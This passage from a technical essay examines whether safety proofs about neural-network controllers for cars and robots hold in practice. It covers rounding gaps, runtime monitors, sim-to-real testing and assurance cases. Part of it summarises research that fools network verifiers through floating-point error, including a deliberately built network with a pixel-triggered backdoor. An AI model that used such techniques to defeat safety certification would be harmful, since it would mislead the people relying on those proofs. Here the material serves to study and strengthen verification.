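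Part of that mismatch came from the simulator's arithmetic. At ten steps a second, Euler's method moves a car that brakes at 5 m/s² about 25 cm too far each second. A monitor that checks against the exact model would therefore reject every second of braking. If the engineer widens the model to allow an extra 25 cm per second, the monitor accepts these steps. The total allowance is small, at most the 1.5 m calculated earlier for a full stop from 30 m/s. The shield could then stay active through ordinary braking and still reject a brake command that speeds the car up.

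## Does the running program match the network that was proved safe?

Even with a perfect model of the road, a proof about a neural network may not cover the program that drives the car. Verifiers usually treat a network as a function on real numbers, computed exactly, but a computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits and rounds after almost every operation. It also runs other code that prepares the network's inputs and acts on its outputs. Both the rounding and this other code can make the running controller differ from the one that was proved safe.

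Much of the evidence about rounding comes from image classifiers, but it matters for driving policies too. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) explains that engineers can use ordinary network verifiers to check whether a policy chooses an unsafe action anywhere in a given set of states. Any weakness in those verifiers therefore also affects the checks on policies.

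### When the order of addition changes the action

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits (about 16 decimal digits in double precision). Suppose a network's output for accelerating is the sum 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 and its output for braking is 0.6. In exact arithmetic the two are equal, so software that chooses the slower action in a tie, like that in the highway study, would brake. In double precision, adding from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, so the car accelerates. Adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6, and the car brakes.

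This example needs an almost exact tie, but rounding can change a result completely when the numbers differ greatly in size. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of $10^{20} + 2020 - 10^{20}$. Working from left to right gives 0, because $10^{20} + 2020$ rounds to $10^{20}$. If the two large numbers cancel first, the result is 2020.

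Engineers often don't know the order of operations their program uses. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons. Graphics processors split long sums among many parallel units, and software libraries switch between algorithms depending on the workload or merge neighbouring layers to save time. Verifiers usually receive a network in a standard file format called ONNX, which does not record the order of operations. Two computers can therefore load the same file and calculate slightly different outputs. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between the verified network and the running one the implementation gap.

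### Pictures that a verifier wrongly certified

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for cases in which this gap makes a certificate false. They trained two small networks, one to recognise handwritten digits and one to recognise objects in small photographs. The property they sought to verify was robustness, meaning that no change to the picture within a given limit per pixel alters the classification. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier, which in principle either proves the property or finds a counterexample.

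They first dimmed a picture to within a ten-millionth of the point where MIPVerify could no longer certify it. They then used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the classification. Finally, they added tiny random changes, within the permitted limit, until rounding errors in the running program changed the classification.

They did this for 32 pictures of each type and five convolution programs that came with PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Image networks use convolution to compare patches of a picture with learned patterns. The table shows how many of the 32 certificates they broke in each case.

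| Convolution program | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Ordinary processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

Of the 320 attempts, 82 succeeded. The Winograd method, which is faster but rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of these successes. A network's certificate can therefore be true on one computer and false on another, or become false when a library changes its algorithm.

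Jia and Rinard placed every picture at the edge of what the verifier would certify, so their 82 successes do not measure how often rounding would matter in ordinary use. For a car, the effect of rounding depends on how steeply the network's outputs change with the gap. If the difference between the outputs for braking and idling changes by 0.01 per metre of gap, a rounding error of one millionth shifts the point where the car starts to brake by 0.1 mm, which is harmless if the proof includes a margin of even 1 cm. But if the difference changes by only one millionth per metre, the same error shifts that point by a metre.

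Jia and Rinard reject the idea of verifying a network for changes of up to 0.1 and claiming robustness only up to 0.09999, because nobody has proved that the rounding errors stay within such a margin. The verifier also uses floating-point arithmetic, and other researchers have seen MIPVerify return "not a number" for some networks. A sound margin needs a proved limit on the rounding errors of both the verifier and the running program.

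Margins help in practice. Jia and Rinard also tested CROWN, a verifier that computes conservative bounds and is sometimes inconclusive. It certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the dimmed ones, so their method found nothing to exploit. They then designed a network to defeat CROWN, and it behaved incorrectly in all five programs despite being certified.

### A network built to fool its verifier

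Designing a network in order to mislead a verifier would make sense for a dishonest supplier whose product needs a safety certificate. Zombori and colleagues studied this case. Their network contains a neuron that, for some inputs, has to calculate

$$\omega - \omega + 1$$

where $\omega$ is larger than $2^{53}$, about nine quadrillion. The running program adds the 1 last and gets 1. If the verifier adds it earlier, rounding removes it and the neuron appears always to output 0. The verifier then misses everything that the neuron can switch on.

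The tests covered 500 versions of the network, 17 values of $\omega$ for each, and three different solvers, the programs that do MIPVerify's calculations. In every case MIPVerify wrongly reported that the classification could not change within the permitted inputs.

An inspector would notice such enormous weights, so Zombori and colleagues also spread them over 20 or 50 layers. With $\omega = 2^{54}$, a typical weight is about 6.5 for 20 layers and 2.1 for 50. This version fooled MIPVerify with all three solvers in 92% to 99% of cases, and in all cases when $\omega$ was larger. They also showed how to attach the design to a digit classifier as a backdoor activated by slightly brightening a pixel in the top left corner.

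Small changes to the network's weights defeat this attack, which relies on two large numbers cancelling. Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks are possible.

A verifier with perfect arithmetic would not solve the problem either. If the running program loses the 1, the verifier correctly finds that the mathematical neuron outputs 1, but the neuron in the car outputs 0. If that neuron is supposed to trigger braking, the car does not brake. The order of addition may also depend on the hardware, so the network could brake correctly in every test on the developers' computer and still fail on the car's computer. Zombori and colleagues therefore argue that verification should cover the network as computers calculate it, with any order of operations they might use.

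Ignoring rounding can also cause false alarms. Cordeiro and colleagues note that for some problems in the annual competition for network verifiers, reported counterexamples may not occur when the network runs in floating-point arithmetic.

### Making the arithmetic match

One remedy is to use whole numbers. Engineers often make a network faster and smaller by quantising it, which means rounding its weights and intermediate values to a small set of levels. Sums of whole numbers are exact in any order if they fit into the available bits.

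Jia and Rinard describe a variant that can still run on floating-point hardware. If every weight and intermediate value is a multiple of 1/16, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of 1/256, or about 0.004. If the calculated sum is wrong by at most 0.001, rounding it to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact result.

The proof has to be about the quantised network, because quantising a network after verification can change its decisions. For example, if a car's network outputs 0.34 for braking and 0.17 + 0.16 = 0.33 for idling, the car brakes because the braking output is higher. Rounding each of the three numbers to one decimal place changes the outputs to 0.3 for braking and 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 for idling, so the car idles. Quantised networks also need different verification methods, which Jia and Rinard considered relatively little studied in 2020.

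Another remedy is to keep floating-point arithmetic but track a lower and an upper bound for every value, rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. The true result and the calculated one both lie between these bounds. This works only for the type of program that the bounds describe. Switching to the Winograd method or a lower-precision chip requires a new analysis. Jia and Rinard ask developers of such verifiers to state which running programs their results cover.

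Engineers can also apply general software verifiers, such as CBMC and ESBMC, to the network's actual code. Cordeiro and colleagues report that these tools handle the size and complexity of neural-network code poorly. Automated testing handles them better but cannot prove the code correct.

Cordeiro and colleagues compared eight existing tools on five features, including support for closing the implementation gap and proofs that a separate program can check. No tool had all five, and α,β-CROWN, one of the best performers in the competition, had none of them. A working group is developing a version of ONNX for safety-related systems, which may remove some of the ambiguity.

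### The code around the network

A network receives lists of numbers, not distances and speeds, and its outputs are numbers too. Cordeiro and colleagues write the whole program as

$$s(u \circ f \circ e)$$

where $e$ turns physical quantities into the network's inputs, $f$ is the network, $u$ turns its outputs into an action, and $s$ is the rest of the software. A network verifier proves a property of $f$ alone. Someone still has to prove that this property, together with $e$ and $u$, gives a correct controller, and that $s$ is safe with such a controller.

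A mistake in $e$ can make the system unsafe even if the proof about the network is correct. Suppose the network was trained on gaps divided by 200 m, so that it receives 0.3 for a gap of 60 m. If the car's software divides by 100 m instead, the network receives 0.6, which in training meant 120 m. In the earlier example with both cars at 30 m/s, the proof permits only braking at 60 m but allows acceleration above 98.75 m. The network may therefore accelerate at 60 m because its input represents a gap of 120 m, where acceleration is allowed.

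Decoding the action can go wrong just as easily. If the training code lists the outputs in the order brake, idle, accelerate, but the car's software lists them alphabetically, a large first output that meant "brake" in training will mean "accelerate" in the car. The highway simulator's brake command had a subtler fault of this type.

Translation also makes verification harder. A network may receive the answer to a yes-or-no question as 0 or 1. The computation needed to check only these two values grows quickly with the number of such inputs, so verifiers usually check the whole range from 0 to 1. They may then find a counterexample where the input is 0.97, a value that can never occur.

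*Vehicle* (2024) uses the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical method for connecting proofs about the network with proofs about the surrounding program. It presents a language, also called Vehicle, in which engineers state properties in terms of the original problem and include the functions $e$ and $u$. Vehicle translates these statements into questions for a network verifier and passes the verifier's result to a theorem prover, which handles the rest of the program. Engineers no longer have to translate properties by hand, but the software in the car must still use the same $e$ and $u$.

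The surrounding code also has to keep to the timing that the proof assumes. If the proof assumes a decision every 0.5 s, the program has to read the sensors, run the network and send the command within that time. Replacing the network with a larger one can break this assumption even if both networks always choose the same actions.

### From a proved model to machine code

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) starts from a model proved safe in KeYmaera X and automatically generates a verified program that surrounds an unverified controller. Because this program checks every action, the controller can be a neural network or anything else, and its arithmetic does not need to be verified.

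Their main example is a robot driving down a corridor. It is $d$ away from the nearest obstacle, can drive at up to $V$, and chooses a new speed $v$ at least every $\varepsilon$ seconds. The proved rule is

$$(d \ge \varepsilon V \ \wedge\ 0 \le v \le V)\ \vee\ v = 0$$

so the robot may move only if it could not reach the obstacle before its next decision, even at top speed. With a top speed of 25 cm/s and a period of 0.22 s, it needs at least 5.5 cm.

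VeriPhy turns this into a running program in three steps:

1. It derives monitors from the model, as ModelPlex does, and adds a fallback that stops the robot. A proof shows that the combination is safe whatever the controller requests, as long as the monitor for the robot's motion accepts each step.
2. It replaces each real number with an interval whose ends are 32-bit whole numbers. A proof in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL shows that the real value always lies inside the interval.
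3. It writes the program in CakeML, a language whose compiler comes with a proof that the machine code behaves as the source code specifies.

A comparison between intervals can be true, false or unknown. For example, if the distance lies between 5.4 and 5.6 cm, whether it is at least 5.5 cm is unknown. The program treats "unknown" as a failure and stops the robot. If a result is too large for 32 bits, the end of the interval becomes infinite instead of wrapping round to a wrong number. Imprecise arithmetic can therefore make the robot stop unnecessarily but cannot make it accept a forbidden action.

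The monitor for the robot's motion is looser than the one for the toy car, which compared the car's position with an exact prediction. If $t^+$ is the time since the last decision and $d^+$ the new distance, it requires

$$0 \le t^+ \le \varepsilon \ \wedge\ d^+ \ge v(\varepsilon - t^+)$$

The remaining distance only has to be enough for the robot to keep moving at its current speed for the rest of the control period. After 0.1 s at 25 cm/s, the required distance is 3 cm. Ordinary sensor noise therefore rarely triggers an alarm. But a motor that runs slightly too fast may go unnoticed until the robot is almost touching the obstacle, so the engineer has to add a margin for this.

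### Tests on a small robot

Bohrer and colleagues tested the program on a GoPiGo3, a small wheeled robot with a laser distance sensor. The robot started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove towards it at 10 to 25 cm/s. One controller stopped the robot correctly. When a second, deliberately faulty controller jumped to full speed near the obstacle, the fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from it. The robot also stopped when the obstacle moved towards it and followed when the obstacle moved away.

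The 32-bit numbers were precise enough. The robot measured time in milliseconds and speed in millimetres per second, so multiplying them gave distances in whole micrometres. The starting distance of 750,000 micrometres needed only 20 bits.

These tests show that the generated program runs on cheap hardware and does not stop the robot too early. They do not measure a failure rate. Because both controllers followed simple rules, the tests also do not show how often a learned policy would trigger the fallback. Bohrer and colleagues also simulated large sensor disturbances and obstacles that moved maliciously. The monitor detected both, but the paper is unclear about the outcome. According to the text, the fallback kept the simulated robot safe, while the plot's caption describes a collision caused by the environment.

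*Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, a short account of the project, mentions further tests in the AirSim simulator and later work that extended the method to a wider range of models.

### A small monitor instead of a large network

The robot's monitors consist of a few comparisons and multiplications, so a proof can cover every rounding step. The first network in the highway study had two layers of 256 units, and the connections between them alone required 65,536 multiplications. *Vehicle* reports that the largest network anyone had verified purely in an interactive theorem prover, the kind of tool used for VeriPhy's proofs, had a few hundred neurons.

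As with any control envelope, the proof does not depend on the policy, so engineers can retrain the network, quantise it or move it to a different chip without repeating the proof. But the monitor stays small only if a simple rule determines which actions are safe.

### What VeriPhy leaves to trust

VeriPhy's guarantee depends on the theorem provers, whose cores contain about 12,000 lines of code. To reduce this dependence, a separate verified checker rechecks KeYmaera X's proofs, which takes 6.5 seconds for the robot. Some parts are still unverified, including the solvers for real arithmetic, a parser and some definitions that the team translated by hand from one prover to another. The guarantee also requires that the unverified controller cannot overwrite the monitor's memory.

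The physical assumptions are harder to justify. The safety theorem requires correct sensor readings, but the laser sensor detected obstacles only about 94% of the time, and its distances could be wrong by up to 3 cm. The model also assumes that the robot stops instantly, but the real robot needed about 2.5 cm to stop from full speed. Bohrer and colleagues describe a safety margin of about 3 cm. If that is the only margin, it covers either the distance error or the stopping distance, but not both at their worst.

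The timing also had little slack. A control cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, mostly because of the sensor's software, and the model allowed at most 220. VeriPhy clears unused memory after every cycle to prevent unpredictable pauses.

The user also has to write the functions that read the sensors and command the motors. VeriPhy formally specifies what these functions must do, and the safety theorem assumes that they do it. If a programmer added the 3 cm margin to the measured distance instead of subtracting it, every proof would still be valid. But at a true distance of 5 cm, the program would receive a value of 8 cm and permit full speed, and the robot would hit the obstacle before its next decision.

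## Do safety results from a simulator hold on the real system?

VeriPhy's proofs assume that the sensors and motors work correctly, and engineers can only find out how they behave by running the machine. Real runs are slow, costly and sometimes dangerous, so developers do most of their safety tests in a simulator and repeat a small share on the real system.

### The same tests in a simulator and on hardware

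Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested simulation results on a real automated car at an industrial testing facility. They specified driving scenarios and safety properties formally, used an algorithm to generate test cases in simulation, and chose some of these to run on the track. They concluded that formal simulation can be effective at finding cases for track testing, and that engineers can systematically measure and bridge the gap between simulation and the track.

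A simulator can be good at suggesting track tests and still miss many real failures. If a simulated crash does not recur on the track, the team has lost some track time. A simulated pass that becomes a crash on the track is more serious, because it reveals a hazard that the simulator omits. Suppose a car fails 50 of 1,000 simulated scenarios, and the team has time for 20 track tests. If the team tests only the failures, it learns nothing about how the car would do on the track in the 950 scenarios it passed. If the team instead tests 20 of those 950 at random and the car passes them all, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still about 14%, or more than 130 of the 950 scenarios.

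*Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) tests a drone policy trained in one simulator by running it unchanged in another, Gazebo, together with PX4, the flight software that also runs on the physical drone. The simulators agreed much more closely on how well the drone flew than on how safely it flew. Over 100 flights, the penalty for deviating from the desired velocity differed by only 13.2% between them, but the deepest incursion into an obstacle averaged 0.1 mm in the training simulator and 18.8 mm in Gazebo, with a worst case of 97.1 mm.

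The paper suggests enlarging the obstacles during training to allow for incursions. A margin equal to the worst incursion in 100 flights still has up to a 1% chance of being too small for the next flight of the same kind. Training with larger obstacles would also produce a new policy, whose incursions might differ.

They then flew the original policy on the physical drone in ten test cases, a tenth of the total, and it entered no obstacle. Ten flights without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. A Vicon motion-capture system helped measure the drone's position, so the flights did not test how well the drone could locate itself without outside help. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) divides the reality gap into differences in observations, actions, next states and rewards. A test can show close agreement in one of these and leave another untested.

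*SafeLoop* (2026) describes moving a learned safeguard from simulation to hardware. The safeguard decides when a robot should return to an earlier safe position. On two real robot arms, with 25 runs of each of three tasks such as stacking cups, it reduced hazards by about 78% without lowering the success rate. It needed no retraining because it receives a short description of the risk instead of camera images, but the program that produces this description needed extra training on labelled real images. The result shows that the safeguard helps on real arms, but the comparison does not show whether the simulator had correctly predicted the size of the reduction.

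A policy can also pass verification in simulation and still be poorly suited to hardware. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) deploys only mathematically certified or statistically verified policies on a real drone and cartpole (a cart that balances a pole). It compares policies from the start and end of training and concludes that successful deployment requires a large safe operating region. This makes sense, because a certificate for a small region stops applying once an unmodelled gust pushes the drone out of it.

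### Correcting the simulator's average

Paired runs can do more than confirm or contradict a simulator. Engineers can use them to correct its results. Suppose a car makes $N$ simulated stops with stopping distances $s_j$, and for $n$ further cases there is both a real distance $r_i$ and a simulated one $s'_i$. A simple corrected estimate of the real average is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,(r_i - s'_i)$$

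If 10,000 simulated stops average 70 m and the real car needs exactly 2 m more in each of 20 paired runs, the estimate for the real car is 72 m and very precise. If the real car instead needs 20 m more in half of the pairs and 16 m less in the other half, the average difference is still 2 m, but the estimate has a standard error of about 4 m. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) explains that the ideal simulator for a method called SureSim is one whose error is the same in every trial, even if that error is large.

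Other methods assume a limit on the gap instead of measuring it. Their certificates hold only if that limit is right, and a cautious limit makes them less precise. Both approaches estimate only average performance, which does not show that half of the stops in the second version of the example take about 90 m.

### Randomising the simulator

Most developers use domain randomisation, which means training the policy in many different simulators instead of waiting for a predictable one. Before each run, the program draws values for quantities such as friction, mass or motor strength from a chosen range, so the policy cannot rely on any single value. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) notes that this has been highly successful in robotics despite limited theoretical understanding.

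*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) sets out the problem formally. Training draws an environment parameter $\xi$ from a distribution $\mu$, while the real system has one fixed value, $\xi^*$, that nobody knows during training. Ordinary training then maximises the average

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[J_\xi(\pi)\big]$$

where $J_\xi(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the environment with parameter $\xi$. Safety depends on what happens at $\xi^*$.

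Suppose a simulator draws a car's braking deceleration uniformly between 5 and 8 m/s² for each run. A policy that approaches a stationary obstacle at 30 m/s and starts to brake 85 m away needs at least 5.3 m/s² to stop in time, so it crashes in about 10% of the simulated runs. A real car whose brakes deliver 5.2 m/s² crashes every time. The 10% is an average over cars with different brakes, each of which would either always crash or never crash in this situation.

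Designing for the worst value in the range would solve this if the real value lies inside the range, but the car would have to start braking from 90 m away. Theoretical work often assumes that the range covers the real system. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) calls this the realizability assumption, which requires the real environment to be one of the simulators. Widening the range of braking strengths cannot make the assumption true if the real car differs from the simulated ones in some other way. If every simulated car brakes instantly and the real one responds after 0.3 s, then at 30 m/s the real car travels 9 m farther before stopping than a simulated car with the same braking strength.

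*Physical AI* mentions one method that sets the range from measured values, then widens or narrows it according to how well the policy performs at the edges of the range. This is a sensible way to train, but the final range depends on what the policy can handle rather than on what the deployed system might do.

*SPiDR* (2025) makes domain randomisation more cautious by penalising the policy during training for visiting states where the randomised simulators predict different next states. In the braking example, the predictions differ most for a car that brakes late and hard, so the penalty favours braking earlier. These differences are a useful warning sign, but they don't reveal an error that all the simulators share, such as leaving out the 0.3 s delay.

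### Fitting the simulator to real data

Engineers can make a simulator more accurate instead of widening the range of conditions it covers. *Protective Policy Transfer* (2020) reports that Tan and colleagues measured the motor behaviour and sensor delays of a four-legged robot, added both to their simulator, and successfully moved a policy to the real robot. When the important causes of mismatch are hard to measure individually, a program can adjust the simulator's parameters until simulated motions match recorded ones. *Traversing the Reality Gap via Simulator Tuning* (2020) found that parameters tuned this way performed better than generic ones.

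A fitted parameter can hide an error in the simulator's equations. Suppose a real car brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 s, but the simulator has no delay. Engineers measure a stopping distance of 39.3 m from 20 m/s and choose the simulator's deceleration to match it.

| Speed | Real stopping distance | Simulator fitted at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 11.3 m | 9.8 m |
| 20 m/s | 39.3 m | 39.3 m |
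| 30 m/s | 84.0 m | 88.5 m |

The fitted deceleration, about 5.1 m/s², is wrong but reproduces every recording. At 10 m/s the simulated car's stopping distance is 1.5 m shorter than the real car's, so a policy trained in the simulator may hit a pedestrian in slow traffic. If the recordings covered several speeds, no single deceleration would fit them all, but a program that minimises the average error would still return the best-fitting value.

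*Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior* (2026) tested fitted models more severely by training robot policies on models of fish behaviour, fitted to recordings of live fish, and then letting the policies interact with real guppies. A live fish reacts to the robot, so here too a new policy changes the data. Even with the best model, a significant gap remained between the simulated and real interactions, and the real results varied more. The authors argue that such tests can reveal limits of the models that are hard to detect by comparing recorded paths alone.

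A policy trained in a simulator that is accurate almost everywhere can still fail on the real system. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) gives an example with five states. The shortest simulated route to the goal passes through a state from which the real system cannot recover, so the policy that is best in simulation fails completely.

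The remedies can still help. The survey *Physical AI* reports a study that combined simulated data with real demonstrations and raised average success from 45% to 83% across six real tasks on a robot arm and a humanoid. About one attempt in six still failed. The survey also warns that success under calibrated conditions does not guarantee transfer to untested conditions.

### Testing a policy before it drives

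Collecting recordings of a new policy means running it before anyone has established that it is safe. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) avoid this with a method called Dejavu, which evaluates the new policy (the "candidate") on real recordings of an older policy already known to be safe.

It reweights the old data to suit the new policy, an approach mentioned earlier. Suppose the old policy brakes with probability 0.9 and coasts with probability 0.1 at a certain distance from an obstacle, while the candidate coasts with probability 0.2. A recording in which the car coasted then counts double, and one in which it braked counts 0.89 times. The weights multiply along the run:

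$$\rho_{0:t} = \prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\tilde\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

where $\tilde\pi$ is the candidate and $\pi$ the old policy. With each cost multiplied by the weight up to that step, the average total cost of the old runs estimates what the candidate would cost on the real system.

From $n$ recordings, Dejavu calculates an upper limit $U_n$ on the candidate's cost. It also adds an allowance $c_{>H}$ for what might happen after the recordings end. If $J_C(\tilde\pi)$ is the true expected cost, the guarantee is

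$$P\big(J_C(\tilde\pi) > U_n + c_{>H}\big) \le \alpha$$

and the candidate may replace the old policy if $U_n + c_{>H}$ is no higher than a chosen cost limit. The guarantee also holds if engineers check after every few runs and stop as soon as the candidate passes.

The method does this by imagining a gambler who starts with 1 euro and bets that the true average cost is below some value $m$. The gambler gains money whenever a recorded cost is low. If the true average is $m$, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 40 euros is at most 1 in 40. Reaching 40 euros at any time is therefore good evidence that the true average is below $m$.

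The quality of the simulator does not affect this guarantee. A bad simulator produces candidates that fail the test or need more recordings to pass it. The guarantee depends on the following assumptions instead:

- Costs have a known maximum.
- No recorded run has a weight above a known limit.
- Nobody used the current recordings, or the results of tests on them, to train or choose the candidate.
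- The initial policy is safe.

The limit on the weights largely determines how much data a test needs. Suppose a run has 500 steps, each step has a cost of at most 1, each later step counts 1% less than the one before, and the expected total must stay below 5. If weights can reach 10, a test with $\alpha$ = 0.025 needs at least 840 recordings, even if every recorded cost is zero. If the candidate behaves exactly like the old policy, so that every weight is 1, the test needs at least 83.

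Weights above the limit also endanger the guarantee. Dejavu cuts them down to the limit, so a crash that should count 100 times might count only 10 times, which makes the candidate look safer than it is. Tangri and Calliess provide a check for this: the average weight should be 1 at every step, so a lower average after cutting shows that some weight is missing. The method also needs an old policy that acts with some randomness. If the old policy never coasts near an obstacle, its recordings don't show what happens when a car coasts there.

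A company that keeps improving its policy will run many tests, so Tangri and Calliess divide a total allowed probability of failure among them, much as Feng and colleagues do for updates to their bounds. In the simplest version, the first test gets half of the total, the next a sixth, then a twelfth, and so on. These shares never add up to more than the total, so the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy stays within it. "Unsafe" here means only that the expected cost exceeds the limit, so the guarantee is much weaker than a theorem about every run.

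Other methods let the policy keep learning on the real system. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* presents SOOPER, which starts from a cautious policy, perhaps one trained in a simulator. SOOPER tries new behaviour where a statistical model of the system suggests this is worthwhile, and returns to the cautious policy when necessary. The paper proves safety throughout learning and tests the method on hardware. SOOPER can switch back in time only if the model's uncertainty estimates are not too low. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) bounds how much data its method needs, but leaves the case where tasks differ from those in training to future work.

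### Errors that experiments can and cannot correct

Real data do not always improve a simulator, because the people who collected them had reasons for acting as they did. *Mind the Sim-to-Real Gap & Think Like a Scientist* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in simulators fitted to historical records. Its examples are a vending machine supply chain and a mobile HIV testing programme, but simulators of cars have the same problem.

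Suppose half of all roads are wet. Hard braking gives 8 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one, and careful drivers brake hard only when the road is dry. If the records don't include the state of the road, hard braking seems always to give 8 m/s². Parikh and colleagues write this error as

$$\beta(s,a) = \sum_h \bar r(s,a,h)\,\big[P_{\text{records}}(h \mid s,a) - P_{\text{now}}(h \mid s)\big]$$

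where $h$ is the hidden condition and $\bar r$ the average result of action $a$ in state $s$. In the example it is 8 × (1 − 0.5) + 4 × (0 − 0.5) = 2 m/s². More records from the same drivers would not reduce it. An experiment in which a coin toss decides when to brake hard would, because the hidden condition could no longer influence the choice. It would show the true average of 6 m/s².

They split the simulator's error in predicting rewards into two parts:

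$$|\hat r_{\text{sim}} - r_{\text{real}}| \le \varepsilon^h + \varepsilon^m$$

Here $\varepsilon^h$ comes from hidden conditions that differ between the records and the present, and randomised experiments can correct it. The other part, $\varepsilon^m$, comes from the simulator's formulas and its limited data. The same split applies to transition probabilities.

Their main result extends the simulation lemma, described earlier, to errors split in this way. If only the rewards are wrong, the error in a policy's expected return is at most

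$$\frac{\varepsilon^h + \varepsilon^m}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma$ = 0.99, $\varepsilon^h$ = 0.02 and $\varepsilon^m$ = 0.01, the bound is 3 on a scale from 0 to 100. Perfect experiments would lower it to 1.

Parikh and colleagues describe $\varepsilon^m$ as irreducible by any further interaction with the real world. That is right if engineers keep a wrong formula, such as a braking formula that omits the delay. But their definition also includes errors from having too few records, which engineers could reduce by collecting more and refitting the simulator. The analysis assumes a finite number of states, actions and hidden conditions, and policies that act only on what they can observe. It also neglects an error that arises because past events can carry information about the hidden condition, on the grounds that this effect fades with time.

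Braking deceleration in the experiments is either 4 or 8 m/s², so estimating its average to within 0.2 m/s² at 95% confidence takes nearly 400 randomised stops. Even then, the result is an average over all roads, which suits a theory based on maximising expected value but not a safety proof.

Some errors persist because the policy never visits the states where they matter. In the HIV example, the simulator predicts few new cases in a district where hardly anyone has been tested, so the planners send no vans there and the prediction never changes. Updating the simulator from everyday operation eventually corrects it for the states the policy visits, but Parikh and colleagues prove that the loss from unvisited states remains. Fallback controllers have a similar problem. A car that drives well almost never brakes fully, so someone has to test full braking deliberately, because ordinary driving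 provides little evidence about the one action its safety proof depends on.

Parikh and colleagues let the operator limit the loss from such experiments in advance, but the simulator calculates that loss. The real loss can exceed the limit by an amount that grows with the simulator's errors. This makes the limit awkward to rely on in a braking test, which is meant to find the simulator's error about braking.

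### How an assurance case joins the evidence

Engineers usually bring proofs, simulated tests and real tests together in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapt an existing method for building such arguments to reinforcement learning. Their version, AMLAS-RL, has six stages:

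1. Describe the system and its surroundings, and decide which safety requirements the learned component must meet.
2. Translate these requirements into terms that the engineers can train and test for.
3. Justify the choice of simulator and write plans for training, testing and verification.
4. Design the reward, train the policy and test it.
5. Let an independent team verify the policy with a plan that the developers have not seen.
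6. Integrate the policy into the real system, test it there and log its errors.

A failure at any stage can send the project back to an earlier one. Stage 3 requires a simulator that reproduces real motion accurately and covers the system's operating conditions. Paired tests belong in this stage, along with the coverage bounds and simulation-gap functions described earlier.

In the example, a simulated delivery vehicle has to reach a goal before its energy runs out. It must succeed in at least 60% of missions, collide with an obstacle in at most 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. After the developers' own tests, the verification team ran 500 missions with random starting positions and 250 that began close to the obstacle. The team also estimated the transition probabilities of a Markov model from another 5,000 simulated missions and analysed it with the model checker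 PRISM.

| | Developers' tests | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Collides | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

According to Imrie and colleagues, the random tests and the model checking both indicate that the vehicle meets its requirements. Tests that start the vehicle near the obstacle contradict this, and the researchers recommend returning to stage 3. This is a good argument for targeted tests, since the policy would have passed based on the other three columns.

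Even without the targeted tests, the evidence for compliance was weaker than it looks. With 500 missions, a measured success rate of 60.8% is compatible with a true rate of about 57%. The limit on time in unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the table gives averages, which can hide a mission that spends much longer there than the others. If nine missions spend 10 steps in unsafe zones and one spends 65, the average is 15.5.

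The agreement between tests and model checking adds very little, because both use the same policy in the same simulator. The vehicle loses one unit of energy per time step, so a state that records the energy also records the time. If 40% of the 5,000 missions are in a certain state after 100 steps, and half of those then move to another, the model also moves 20% of the total probability there. Unless the team rounded the energy to coarse steps, the model's probability of reaching the goal therefore equals the share of the 5,000 missions that reached it, which the team could have counted directly.

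Model checking can still expose mistakes in how people state a requirement. The published formulas swap the labels for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so read literally, they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so the error is probably only in the paper. A similar error in a real project could lead engineers to certify the wrong behaviour.

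Independent verification does not protect against a faulty simulator if both teams use the same one. Imrie and colleagues write that their simulator, Safety-Gymnasium, can capture the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. This claim is reasonable because the vehicle exists only in simulation. They plan to train in a simulator such as Gazebo and then repeat the task with a physical robot, and stage 3 will then need real measurements.

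## Can general-purpose AI systems meet the same requirement?

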